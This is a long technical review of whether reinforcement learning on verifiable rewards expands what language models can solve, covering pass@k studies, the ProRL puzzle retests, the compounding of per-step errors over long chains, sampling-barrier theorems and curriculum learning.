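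Low perplexity does show that the trained model writes in a style the base model predicts well. This fits the earlier calculation that a small change per token can turn near-certain failure into success. But two problems are a small sample, and neither result shows whether the base model would have produced the decisive steps.

### Problems kept, gained and lost

A pass@k curve shows only the net change in problems solved, so it stays the same if training gains ten problems and loses ten. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the base and trained models problem by problem, recording whether both models, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither solved each problem at least once. They used up to 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects, including programming, science and factual questions.

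| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
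| OVR-7B (problems with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

After RL, all eight models had lost more solvable problems than they had gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 and gained 48, 39 of them outside mathematics. Every model except OLMo-2 could still solve at least 93 per cent of the problems its base model could solve, and OLMo-2 could still solve 88 per cent.

Some of these changes are due to luck. A problem with a success probability near one over the number of samples can easily be solved in one test and missed in the next. The 95 per cent upper limit on the success probability is about 0.00037 after 8,192 failures but 0.012 after only 256, so the model might still solve a problem counted as unsolved in a 256-sample test about once in 86 attempts. But if training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a split of 175 to 48.

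How a test grades answers can affect scores more than RL does. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, solved 63.2 per cent of the Minerva problems when given 256 attempts at each. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.9 per cent for the same model, benchmark and number of attempts. Chen and colleagues accepted an answer if any boxed expression in the response was correct, and they say this helped most on Minerva. Their prompts and length limits may also have differed. The gap of nearly 18 points is about twice the 9-point lead that Yue and colleagues found for the base model over the RL-trained model on the same benchmark. Standard RL still lowered pass@256 on Minerva in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the direction of the effect holds under their grading rule, but its size on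 any one benchmark is less certain.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On the 675 problems of the Olympiad benchmark, SFT gained 49 and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. With a single attempt, DAPO did better than SFT on several benchmarks, including Minerva, where it scored 40.8 per cent against 36.0. The comparison shows that training could still increase the number of problems the base model was able to solve. The two methods are not quite on equal terms, because the SFT model is given worked solutions to imitate and the DAPO model has to find its own.

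### ProRL's contrary claim

A 2025 paper on ProRL, the method for long runs with periodic resets, reached the opposite conclusion from the sceptics. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several kinds of problem, including logic puzzles, and reported that RL had found solution paths entirely absent from the base model. They wrote that the trained model succeeded every time on many tasks where the base model failed however often it tried. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k, and suspected that earlier studies had covered only one subject and stopped training too soon.

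Wu and colleagues ran the puzzles again with up to 16,384 attempts, focusing on types that the ProRL paper had described as hard for the base model. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. The team also clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more ways of writing the same answer, because the base model often wrote a fraction or a list in a form that the checker rejected. The ProRL model had learned the expected form by training on puzzles from the same collection.

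In nine of the 15 puzzle types reported, the base model eventually solved every problem, as ProRL did, but it could need far more attempts. On a dice puzzle, ProRL solved 18 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and all of them within 32. The base model solved none within four attempts, 54 per cent within 2,048 and all of them within 8,192. The statement that the base model fails regardless of the number of attempts was therefore wrong for puzzles like this, though it was nearly right for anyone who can't run thousands of attempts and check the answers.

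On three types of problem, ProRL still led the base model at the largest number of attempts. In one, the model must colour a network of 20 points so that no two connected points match. ProRL solved 88 per cent of these at the first attempt and all of them within eight, while the base model solved none at first and 90 per cent within 4,096. The base model's success rate was still rising steeply, so it would probably catch up with more attempts. A planning task named boxnet gives clearer evidence of a new skill. ProRL solved 9.7 per cent of these problems at the first attempt and 49 per cent within 16,384, compared with 2.4 and 35 per cent for the base model. A lead that grows with the number of attempts is hard to explain as greater reliability on problems the base model could already solve.

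On the remaining three types, the base model overtook ProRL. In puzzles about family relationships, ProRL solved 84 per cent on the first attempt and 88 per cent within 1,024 attempts, while the base model rose from 14 per cent to 100. Guessing probably matters a great deal here, because the answer is a word such as "aunt" and the number of possible answers is limited. Wu and colleagues note that their checks may cover only the final answer and that even rare false successes affect the counts when a model gets many attempts.

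Their retest supports a weaker version of the ProRL claim. For a few types of puzzle, long training on varied problems let the model solve some that the base model could not solve even with a very large number of samples. On the standard benchmarks, however, the problems that only the base model solved outnumbered those that only the trained model solved.

### Lost variety can hide gains

A trained model may have better methods than its base model but still do worse at k = 1,000 because it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers over 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. It fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats after ProRL training, roughly equivalent to spreading attempts evenly over two answers instead of three or four. For DAPO-32B, it fell from 1.61 to 0.61. In both cases, the entropy of individual tokens rose, so the models' wording became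 more varied even though their final answers became less so.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly at large k but still did worse than the base model. They infer that lost variety explains only part of the decline. But token entropy can recover without the variety of answers recovering, so their test probably understates how much of the decline is due to lost variety.

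Adding a small KL penalty, which in the ideal calculation preserves the base model's variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In a shorter run, sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 helped a little.

Chen and colleagues counted the gains and losses that make up this decline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tested it on 976 problems from other sources, with 256 attempts at each. Before training, the model solved 711 and failed 265. After two epochs, it solved 70 of the 265. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

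Many of the gains consist of a single correct answer, and Chen and colleagues calculated how easily luck could produce them. If training changes nothing, a success is as likely to fall in the 256 attempts before training as in the 256 after it. A single success therefore has a 50 per cent chance of coming after training, and five successes have about a 3 per cent chance of all doing so. Of the 38 problems gained at the end, 3 had five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 lost, which had that many before training. Over six checkpoints, 11 of the 265 problems reached five successes at least once. So RL did bring some new problems within reach, but few of the gains are firm, and by the end there were far more firm losses.

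Chen and colleagues explain that most updates in standard RL go to problems the model can already solve if given enough attempts. If a model solves a training problem once in eight samples, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts is practically 1. Further updates can make the model more reliable, but they can't raise its pass@256, and they make its answers less varied. On Minerva and Olympiad together, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

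To test this, they trained only on problems for which all eight samples had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from eight wrong answers, so they used a rule that scores each wrong answer −1. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the higher the success rate, the larger the drop.

Chen and colleagues take the experiment as confirmation that RL expands what a model can solve. It does show that RL doesn't have to lower pass@k. But it is ambiguous evidence of new reasoning, because the training never rewarded a correct answer. It only made sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifted probability to other outputs, so the model might have solved more problems simply by trying a wider range of answers. The problems are also less difficult than they look, since a model that solves a problem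 5 per cent of the time will still fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

They then built a training method that gives the most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those the model solves at least half the time. With this method, the model's pass@256 equalled or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks tested, while with ordinary RL on the same data it fell below the base model's. The largest gain, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, was three problems and came from a single training run.

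### Small models and short runs

The largest model in any of these tests has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer. The researchers' own training runs lasted a few hundred steps. AI companies train much larger models with far more RL, so extrapolating from these results to those models is risky in either direction.

The evidence on run length is mixed. In one run by Wu and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 Olympiad problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two harder benchmarks, it had a small net gain for part of the run, then a net loss. More training with the same recipe and the same kind of problem made the results worse. ProRL, which used longer training on a wider mix of problems, produced gains on some puzzles that no one has shown for the short runs, but it also had net losses.

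Among the models tested on text alone, the two with 14 billion parameters lost the fewest problems. This may be because of their size or their training recipe, but the comparison can't separate the two. These models also had little room to gain new problems. Of the 501 problems that neither AceReason-Nemotron 14B nor its base model solved, 315 were factual questions, which reasoning can't answer if the model hasn't learned the facts.

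### Access at a budget

All of these tests check whether a model produced at least one accepted answer within a fixed number of attempts. They can therefore overlook a large improvement and count a negligible decline. On a hard version of the colouring puzzle, the base model solved 12 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and needed 2,048 attempts to solve them all. ProRL solved 96 per cent at the first attempt. Because both models eventually solved every problem, Wu and colleagues count the whole improvement as preservation. If the success rate on another problem falls from one in 5,000 attempts to one in 50,000, it will probably count as a loss, although no user would notice the difference.

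The tests also accept any method that reaches a correct answer. A model can colour a network by trying colours until something fits or by working through the most connected points first, and both get the same mark. If RL replaced the first method with the second, pass@k at a large budget would not change. Likewise, the tests don't show whether ProRL's extra boxnet solutions come from a planning method that the base model lacked or from the base model's own steps, carried out reliably enough to reach the end.

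## How can a chain of familiar steps become a new ability?

A model may be able to perform each step of a long task and still almost never finish it, because every step is another chance to fail. If training makes each step more reliable, the model can go from almost always failing the task to regularly completing it. Training can also make the model more likely to take the right steps. In both cases the model could already perform each step, so people disagree about whether the result is a new ability.

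### How errors multiply

Suppose a task takes n steps and the model carries out each one correctly with probability p, its step reliability. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the answer, the model succeeds with probability p^n. In the earlier example, with 20 steps and p = 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At p = 0.95, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

Sampling more answers makes up for little of this difference. With k attempts at a chain of n steps, the expected number of successes is k × p^n, which equals one when n = log k / log(1/p). For 1,024 attempts, that length is 10 steps at p = 0.5 and about 135 steps at p = 0.95.

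| Step reliability p | Success on 20 steps | Steps at which one attempt has a 50% chance | Steps at which 1,024 attempts give one expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 3.1 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 13.5 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 | 690 |

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.5, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the number of attempts it needs on average by 1,024, to about a million. For any fixed number of attempts, raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the longest feasible chain about 13.5 times as long. In a pass@k test with 1,024 samples, a model with p = 0.5 has about a 99.9% chance of failing a 20-step problem on every sample.

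*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains matter most when a model is already good. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the chain that the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### Choosing the steps and carrying them out

The formula p^n assumes that the model sets out on the right steps. Often it doesn't, as with the model that could reverse a word and double its letters but planned to do both only once in 10,000 attempts. Let a be the attempt rate, the probability that the model sets out on the right combination. Its chance of success is then

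a × p^n.

RL could raise either factor, but a low value of one limits the gain from raising the other. Take a 20-step task with an attempt rate of a = 0.001 and a per-step reliability of p = 0.95, which the model solves about once in 2,800 attempts. Perfect reliability would improve that only to once in 1,000, while raising the attempt rate to 0.9 would give a success rate of 32 per cent. If p were 0.5, a model that always chose the right plan would still succeed only about once in a million attempts.

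Raising the attempt rate a multiplies success by the same factor on short and long chains, if a doesn't change with length. Raising the per-step success rate p helps more on long chains, and an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies success by 1.1 on two steps and by 2.9 on 20. Testing a model on chains of several lengths could therefore help show whether training has changed a or p, although longer plans are usually also harder to choose.

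The split is an analytical device, and a network need not contain separate parts for choosing and executing. Still, some experiments come close to measuring the two factors. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) sorted models' solutions into patterns, such as checking each inequality as it comes or checking them all at the end. They measured each pattern's success rate by starting the model on a partial solution of that type and letting it finish. In a puzzle about reaching a target number by adding and subtracting, RL increased how often the model chose the most successful pattern (a), while each pattern's success rate (p) stayed about the same. Chen, Li and Zou found such stability only in some cases, and all the patterns came from the base model's answers.

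*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that RL helped most with choosing steps. It used GPT-4o to name the cause of each failed attempt during training. Errors of planning and strategy fell more in every model than procedural errors, which did not fall at all in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because GPT-4o gave each failure a single cause, this method can miss procedural slips in attempts that also had a bad plan.

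*Select and Improve* (2026) found changes in both factors. The researchers first used SFT to train models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. RL then taught the models trained on both strategies to match the strategy to the type of problem, and it also made backward reasoning itself more successful. Models trained on only one strategy could not switch to a better one, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60 per cent for forward reasoning and 50 per cent for backward.

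### Training on single operations

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests how much a model can achieve just by getting better at individual steps. The researchers invented notations for four algebraic systems, based on coded journeys along a line, the rotors of a cipher machine, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube. In the cipher system, a state is three letters. Combining two states adds the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as zero and wrapping round after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B.

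Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were trained with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 problems, each with a single operation, then tested on 800 problems with two to five operations. If the success rate on each operation in a five-operation problem rises from 30 to 70 per cent, multiplying the five rates predicts that success on the whole problem will rise from 0.24 to 17 per cent, even though training never included a chain.

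The researchers counted a problem as out of reach if the base model failed it in all 128 attempts, and as feasible if a model solved it at least one time in eight. After training, 22.6 per cent of the out-of-reach problems had become feasible, with an average success rate of 60 per cent. But 128 failures don't rule out a low success rate. A model that solves a problem 0.24 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. The base models would probably have solved some of these problems if given the larger number of attempts that Yue and colleagues used.

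To test the explanation, the researchers had the models perform each operation separately, gave them the correct intermediate results, and multiplied the success rates. The correlations between this product and success on the whole problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.96, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of operations rose. Some Llama and Gemma models scored near zero on both measures before training.

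This is good evidence that success on these problems depends on how reliably a model performs each step, but it doesn't show that the predicted and observed rates are equal. The correlation would be perfect even if the models always succeeded half as often as predicted. The problems also state which operations to perform, so the attempt rate was probably high once a model understood the notation. Rewards started near zero even on single operations, and part of the early gain may have come from learning to write answers in the required form.

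After training, Llama and Gemma models were often much better at single operations they had been bad at, but worse at some they had mastered. Qwen models lost little. The researchers attribute the losses to RL maximising the average reward, which can rise while success on a minority of problems falls. Chains magnify such losses too. If the success rate on one operation drops from 0.95 to 0.6, the chance of solving a problem that uses it twice falls by more than half. This may account for some of the problems that models can no longer solve in pass@k tests after training.

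### Where the formula breaks down

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and has p = 0.9 on the other half. Its average step reliability is 0.95, which would give 36 per cent success on 20 steps if errors were independent. Its actual success rate is 56 per cent because the errors are concentrated in half of the tasks.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench* on software workflows of up to 20 dependent subtasks and found that a model can complete long chains more often than its success on single subtasks predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of single subtasks. If each subtask succeeded independently, it would pass about 35 per cent of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. Wan and colleagues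 also think that success is correlated within a session, so a model that handles the early subtasks tends to handle the later ones.

The formula overestimates accuracy on chained mathematics problems. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school word problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. The formula predicts that it would solve 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains and 56.8 per cent of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1 and 20.1 per cent. Motwani and colleagues add a separate factor for skills that only chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

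Better single steps don't always help with chains of this kind. In *R-Horizon* (2025), RL on single problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 93.6 to 95.6 per cent, but its success on chains of eight problems fell from 11.8 to 8.4 per cent. The formula predicts a rise from 59 to 70 per cent. The algebra problems may have followed the formula more closely because their steps are short and require little to be kept track of.

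Models can also become less reliable at a step as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied list. The prompt stated which number to add at each turn, so the models didn't have to plan. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the first experiment, with 32 billion parameters, kept the total correct through 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Qwen models that had learned through RL to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors, but it could also have helped that they didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns.

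The assumption that one mistake spoils the answer does not hold for a model that corrects itself. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, and the model detects 80 per cent of its mistakes and retries those steps once. Each step then succeeds 97.2 per cent of the time, and success on 20 steps rises from 12 to 57 per cent. We could describe the checking as greater step reliability or as a better plan that includes checks, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

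Many problems also have several valid routes. The chance of success is then a sum over routes, which differ in how often the model tries them, how reliable they are and how long they are. Training can shift a model from a long route to a short one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed this shift in a small model that they had pretrained to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. With one rule turning "ae" into "c" and another turning "bc" into "a", the model needs two steps to reduce "bae" to "a". RL first made the single steps more common, and later the model began to do such pairs in one step. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, halving a 20-step route in this way would raise success from 12 to 35 per cent, provided the combined steps were as reliable as the old ones. It is hard to say whether the model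 has then become better at old steps or has acquired a new one, because people can define a single step differently.

### Does a higher ceiling count as a new ability?

In the online discussion of Yue and colleagues' results, one participant used the example of a 20-step task with p = 0.5 at each step to show how RL could produce new abilities on long tasks. Another replied that this raises the limit on what the model can do but doesn't remove it. If RL only makes a model succeed on the first attempt at tasks it could already solve in many attempts, then its gains on long tasks must eventually stop, even if they are very large.

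The formula supports the objection in two ways. First, as long as p is below 1, some chains are too long for the model to complete reliably. Second, and more importantly, a single missing step is enough to block a task. If a model gets each of 19 steps right 99 per cent of the time but gets the twentieth right once in a million attempts, it will almost never finish, and perfecting the other 19 would barely help.

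Still, people ordinarily call a large enough rise in a model's success rate a new ability. Raising the rate on a problem from one in a million attempts to 36 per cent makes the model useful for that problem. At the lower rate, a user without an automatic check couldn't find the one correct answer among the million. Retries are also risky when a model acts in the world, for example by making a payment. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, models differed far more in reliability than in what they could do at least once. The gap between the best and worst models was 7 percentage points for the share of tasks passed at least once in five attempts, and 44 points for the share passed all five times.

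The reply seems right about usefulness. Under Yuan and colleagues' definition, the trained model's way of combining steps also counts as a new skill if it solves problems that were previously out of reach. But the reply doesn't show that improving reliability can keep producing such gains. There may be little left to improve on simple steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of sixteen open-weight models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on logic chains of up to 64 steps. Even 94 per cent accuracy at that length requires a per-step success rate of p = 0.999.

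How much the ceiling matters also depends on what a model can build from familiar steps. A formal proof may use only a few rules of inference, so a model that applied them all perfectly could carry out every step needed to prove theorems that nobody has proved. But applying the rules perfectly wouldn't help it choose the right sequence of steps, and with ten possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences.

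## Can RL find a combination that almost never succeeds?

RL can find such a combination if the model can first earn rewards on shorter problems that use the same steps. If the model is rewarded only for solving the whole problem, finding the combination may take more samples than any training run can generate. This is the strongest sceptical argument, and it holds even if every answer has a probability above zero.

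### The wait for a first success

RLVR learns only from answers the model samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the training program samples eight answers each time it visits the problem. Nearly every visit produces eight wrong answers, from which GRPO learns nothing, and the first correct answer arrives after about 125,000 visits on average. In a run that visits the problem 500 times, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 0.4 per cent. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, a million attempts at this one problem require generating ten billion tokens.

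The first success also takes the most visits. If each success doubles the model's success rate, the second takes about 62,500 more visits, the third about 31,250, and so on. In total, the process takes roughly 250,000 visits, half of them before the first reward.

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, which weakens the argument somewhat. If 10,000 training problems all need the same rare combination, the first success should come after each problem has been visited 12 or 13 times, and the resulting update may help with all of them. It is unclear whether one rewarded answer would change the model enough to matter.

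Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved a version of the sceptical argument in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Their model writes N tokens from a vocabulary of k, each prompt has exactly one correct response, and training adjusts only the model's last layer. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a simple RL algorithm can raise this probability to 1 − ε with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α + 1/ε. On prompts where the base model does little better than random guessing, which succeeds with probability k^(−N), the number of checks can grow exponentially with N. In the worst case, no algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can avoid this.

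They describe such prompts as outside the base model's support, but the correct response still has a positive probability, so the softmax objection to the support theorem doesn't apply to their result. They also assume a single correct response, which is unrealistic because a real solution can be worded in many ways. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of α is the total probability of all correct answers.

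The number of guesses needed no longer grows exponentially with the answer's length if a checker can judge each token as the model writes it. With 10 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are 10^20 possible answers, but a learner that finds out after each token whether the answer is still correct needs at most 200 guesses. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, when a prompt's correct response started with a probability near zero, that probability stayed near zero under outcome rewards but rose under token-by-token rewards.

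### Coverage over answers and over blocks

Coverage measures how much probability the base model already gives to the behaviour that training aims for. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) compares the base model with π*, the best policy under a KL penalty. Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under the base model. A large coefficient means poor coverage. In the earlier example with c = one in a million and b = 20, π* makes each correct answer about a million times more likely, so the coefficient is about a million, which is also roughly the number of samples needed for one success.

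They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it must either draw about as many samples as the coefficient or check at least an eighth of all possible answers. The result requires a weak enough penalty and enough adjustable parameters. In their hard case, a single prompt has one hidden good answer. The algorithm can either keep sampling until the answer appears or try parameter settings blindly, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

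An algorithm can keep the number of reward checks small even without good coverage. SpannerSampling draws many answers but checks their rewards only when a pair of answers differs enough from the pairs it has already scored. This saves a lot of work if people have to grade the answers. In RLVR, though, checking answers usually takes little compute and generating them takes most of it, so poor coverage remains a barrier.

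In the earlier chain of 20 steps, each right half the time, an ideal policy makes each correct step twice as likely and the whole correct chain about a million times as likely, so coverage is good over single steps but poor over whole answers. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the smaller, per-step ratio. It restarts the model from selected partial answers and learns the steps from last to first. To guarantee that this works, they assume that the ideal policy can be written, at every position, as the base model with new weights on a fixed set of features. They present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

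### Do the steps need their own rewards?

Token-by-token rewards removed the exponential scaling in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that outcome rewards can be nearly as informative if the data have good coverage. Their method takes recorded attempts, each with only a total reward, and estimates a reward for every step by choosing values whose sums best match the totals. Compared with using true step-by-step rewards, this multiplies the amount of data needed by at most a power of the number of steps.

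The theorem requires the recorded attempts to cover the situations a good policy would meet and the actions it would take in them, but the attempts may reach those situations by any route. Suppose the task is to add digits and keep only the last digit of the running total. There are only ten possible totals at each step, so an attempt with an early mistake can still supply useful data about later steps.

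For a language model, the situation is normally the whole text so far. Two attempts with the same running total but different earlier text are in different situations, so covering the last situation means covering the entire answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as an action. Their result therefore does not help a language model that almost never samples a correct answer. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards as the number of reward parameters grows.

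### Building long solutions from short ones

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems such as the running total. Each problem has a starting state and T inputs. An unknown rule combines the current state with the next input to give the next state, and the model must predict the final state. Because the same rule applies at every step and the state contains everything that matters about the past, any stretch of a long problem is itself a complete short problem.

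They assume that the base model is competent only on blocks of B steps, where B is much smaller than T. Its answer coverage coefficient at length B is 1 divided by its probability of giving the correct final state on the block where that probability is lowest. Its sequence coverage coefficient is defined the same way, but for getting every state in the block right. If the model gets each step right half the time, the sequence coefficient is 32 for five steps and 32^4, or about a million, for 20.

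Their algorithm, AutoLearn.RL, works as follows:

1. It cuts a long problem into blocks. The base model guesses the final state of the first block until the checker accepts a guess. That state becomes the start of the second block, and the process continues to the end of the problem.
2. It trains a model on some of these blocks by sampling chains of states, keeping those with a correct final state and fitting the model to them.
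3. It trains further models, concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. This technique, called boosting, turns several mediocre predictors into an accurate one.
4. It applies the combined model to each block in turn, using the predicted final state of one block as the start of the next. With four blocks, an error rate of 1/16 per block keeps the error rate on the whole problem to at most 25 per cent.
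5. It repeats the procedure with more weight on the long problems it still gets wrong, and a final vote brings the error rate down to a target ε.

The main theorem puts the number of checks at roughly

d/ε + (T/B) × d × (answer coefficient at B) + d × (sequence coefficient at B),

where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Direct RL on the full problems needs roughly d/ε times the sequence coefficient at length T. Take T = 20, B = 5 and ε = 0.1, with 32 for both block coefficients. AutoLearn.RL then needs about 170d checks and direct RL about 10 million d. For 40 steps, the figures are about 300d and 11 trillion d. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so these numbers show how the costs grow, not what a real run would cost.

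This requires the checker to judge guesses at the end of every block, which gives the learner information that a reward for the final answer alone does not. The theorem is therefore consistent with the barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found. An earlier paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), analyses a model that uses its own performance to choose which full-length problems to train on. With this method, poor coverage adds a one-off amount of extra work that hardly depends on the target accuracy but still depends on coverage of the full answer.

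### A worked example

Ordinary RL on problems of increasing length can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a step reliability of 0.5 and a checker can grade problems of 5, 10 and 20 steps. In the table, the improvement in step reliability at each stage is an assumption, and the rest is calculated.

| Problems in training | Success rate at the start of the stage | Groups of eight with a success | Step reliability after the stage |
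|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 3.1% | 22% | 0.90 |
| 10 steps | 35% | 97% | 0.95 |
| 20 steps | 36% | 97% | 0.99 |

If training had started with the 20-step problems, about one group in 131,000 would have contained a success. After the five-step stage alone, the model solves 20-step problems about once in eight attempts, although it has never trained on one.

A curriculum can also raise the attempt rate. Suppose a model carries out every operation perfectly, but after finishing one it goes on to the next only 1 per cent of the time. It completes a pair of operations once in 100 attempts and a chain of 20 once in 10^38, which is too rare to find with any feasible number of samples. When it trains on pairs, about one group in 13 contains a success. If this training raises the chance of going on to 90 per cent at every step, the model completes the chain of 20 in 13.5 per cent of attempts.

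Both calculations assume that what the model learns on short problems carries over to long ones. They also assume that the model sometimes solves the shortest problems. If it gets one particular step right only once in a million attempts, practising shorter chains that contain the step will not help much, because the model will almost never solve those either.

### When rewarded answers point the wrong way

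A model can also sample many correct answers and still learn the wrong procedure. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* analyses this possibility with a model that already has a fixed set of skills. At each of S steps, the model chooses one skill, which determines the next token. Training changes only which skills the model chooses, so it changes the attempt rate but not step reliability.

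The analysis depends on the task-advantage ratio. For a given skill at a given step, this is the chance of a correct final answer when the model chooses the skill, divided by the chance when it does not. On average, RL makes the model more likely to choose the skill if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some α > 0, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. If this remains true as the correct choices become more likely, RL finds the right combination in a number of updates that grows roughly as S^2.

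Problems that tolerate mistakes can meet this condition. If each wrong choice halves the chance of a correct final answer, the right choice at any step doubles that chance compared with a wrong one, however long the chain is. The model also gets rewarded sooner. If it makes each of 20 choices correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in 315 attempts, compared with about once in a million if any mistake makes the final answer wrong.

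Parity problems give a much weaker signal. The model reads a string of values, each +1 or −1, and must multiply those in certain positions without being told which positions count. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so the model is often rewarded. But a correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 20 positions and a model that starts by choosing at random, the theorem's α is only about one in 500,000, and learning time can grow exponentially with the number of positions.

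In the failure case, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, while writing 2, 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1. Let p be the chance that the model writes a 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only when p is above 1/3. Below that value, RL makes 2 more likely, and the model settles on 2, 2, which is correct half the time. At p = 0.3, RL fails because 2, 2 earns more reward at the start, not because 1, 1 is rare, since 1, 1 already appears in 9 per cent of samples.

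The sampling barrier remains despite the positive result, because the procedure in the analysis samples until it gets a correct answer, and all of that sampling counts as one update. At a success rate of one in a million, a single early update would need about a million samples for each prompt in the batch.

### Conditions that real training may not meet

Many mathematics datasets provide only a final answer, so an automatic checker can't confirm where a block should end. Programming and formal proofs are more suitable, because a programmer can write tests for a program's separate functions, and a formal proof checker can verify a lemma before the model uses it in a longer proof.

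Rajaraman and colleagues also assume a deterministic rule, and they require both the rule and the trained model to use only the current state. Language models can refer back to anything in the text so far. Letting a state stand for a whole block of text makes the assumption milder, but a proof may still depend on a definition from many pages earlier. Their coverage condition applies to every possible block, so one kind of block that the base model almost never solves would make the guarantee very weak.

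The skill-selection model is also limited because it treats the choice at each step as separate, so learning which skill to use at step 3 has no direct effect on the choice at step 4. The curriculum in the worked example depends on this kind of transfer between steps, and only experiments can show whether language models are capable of it.

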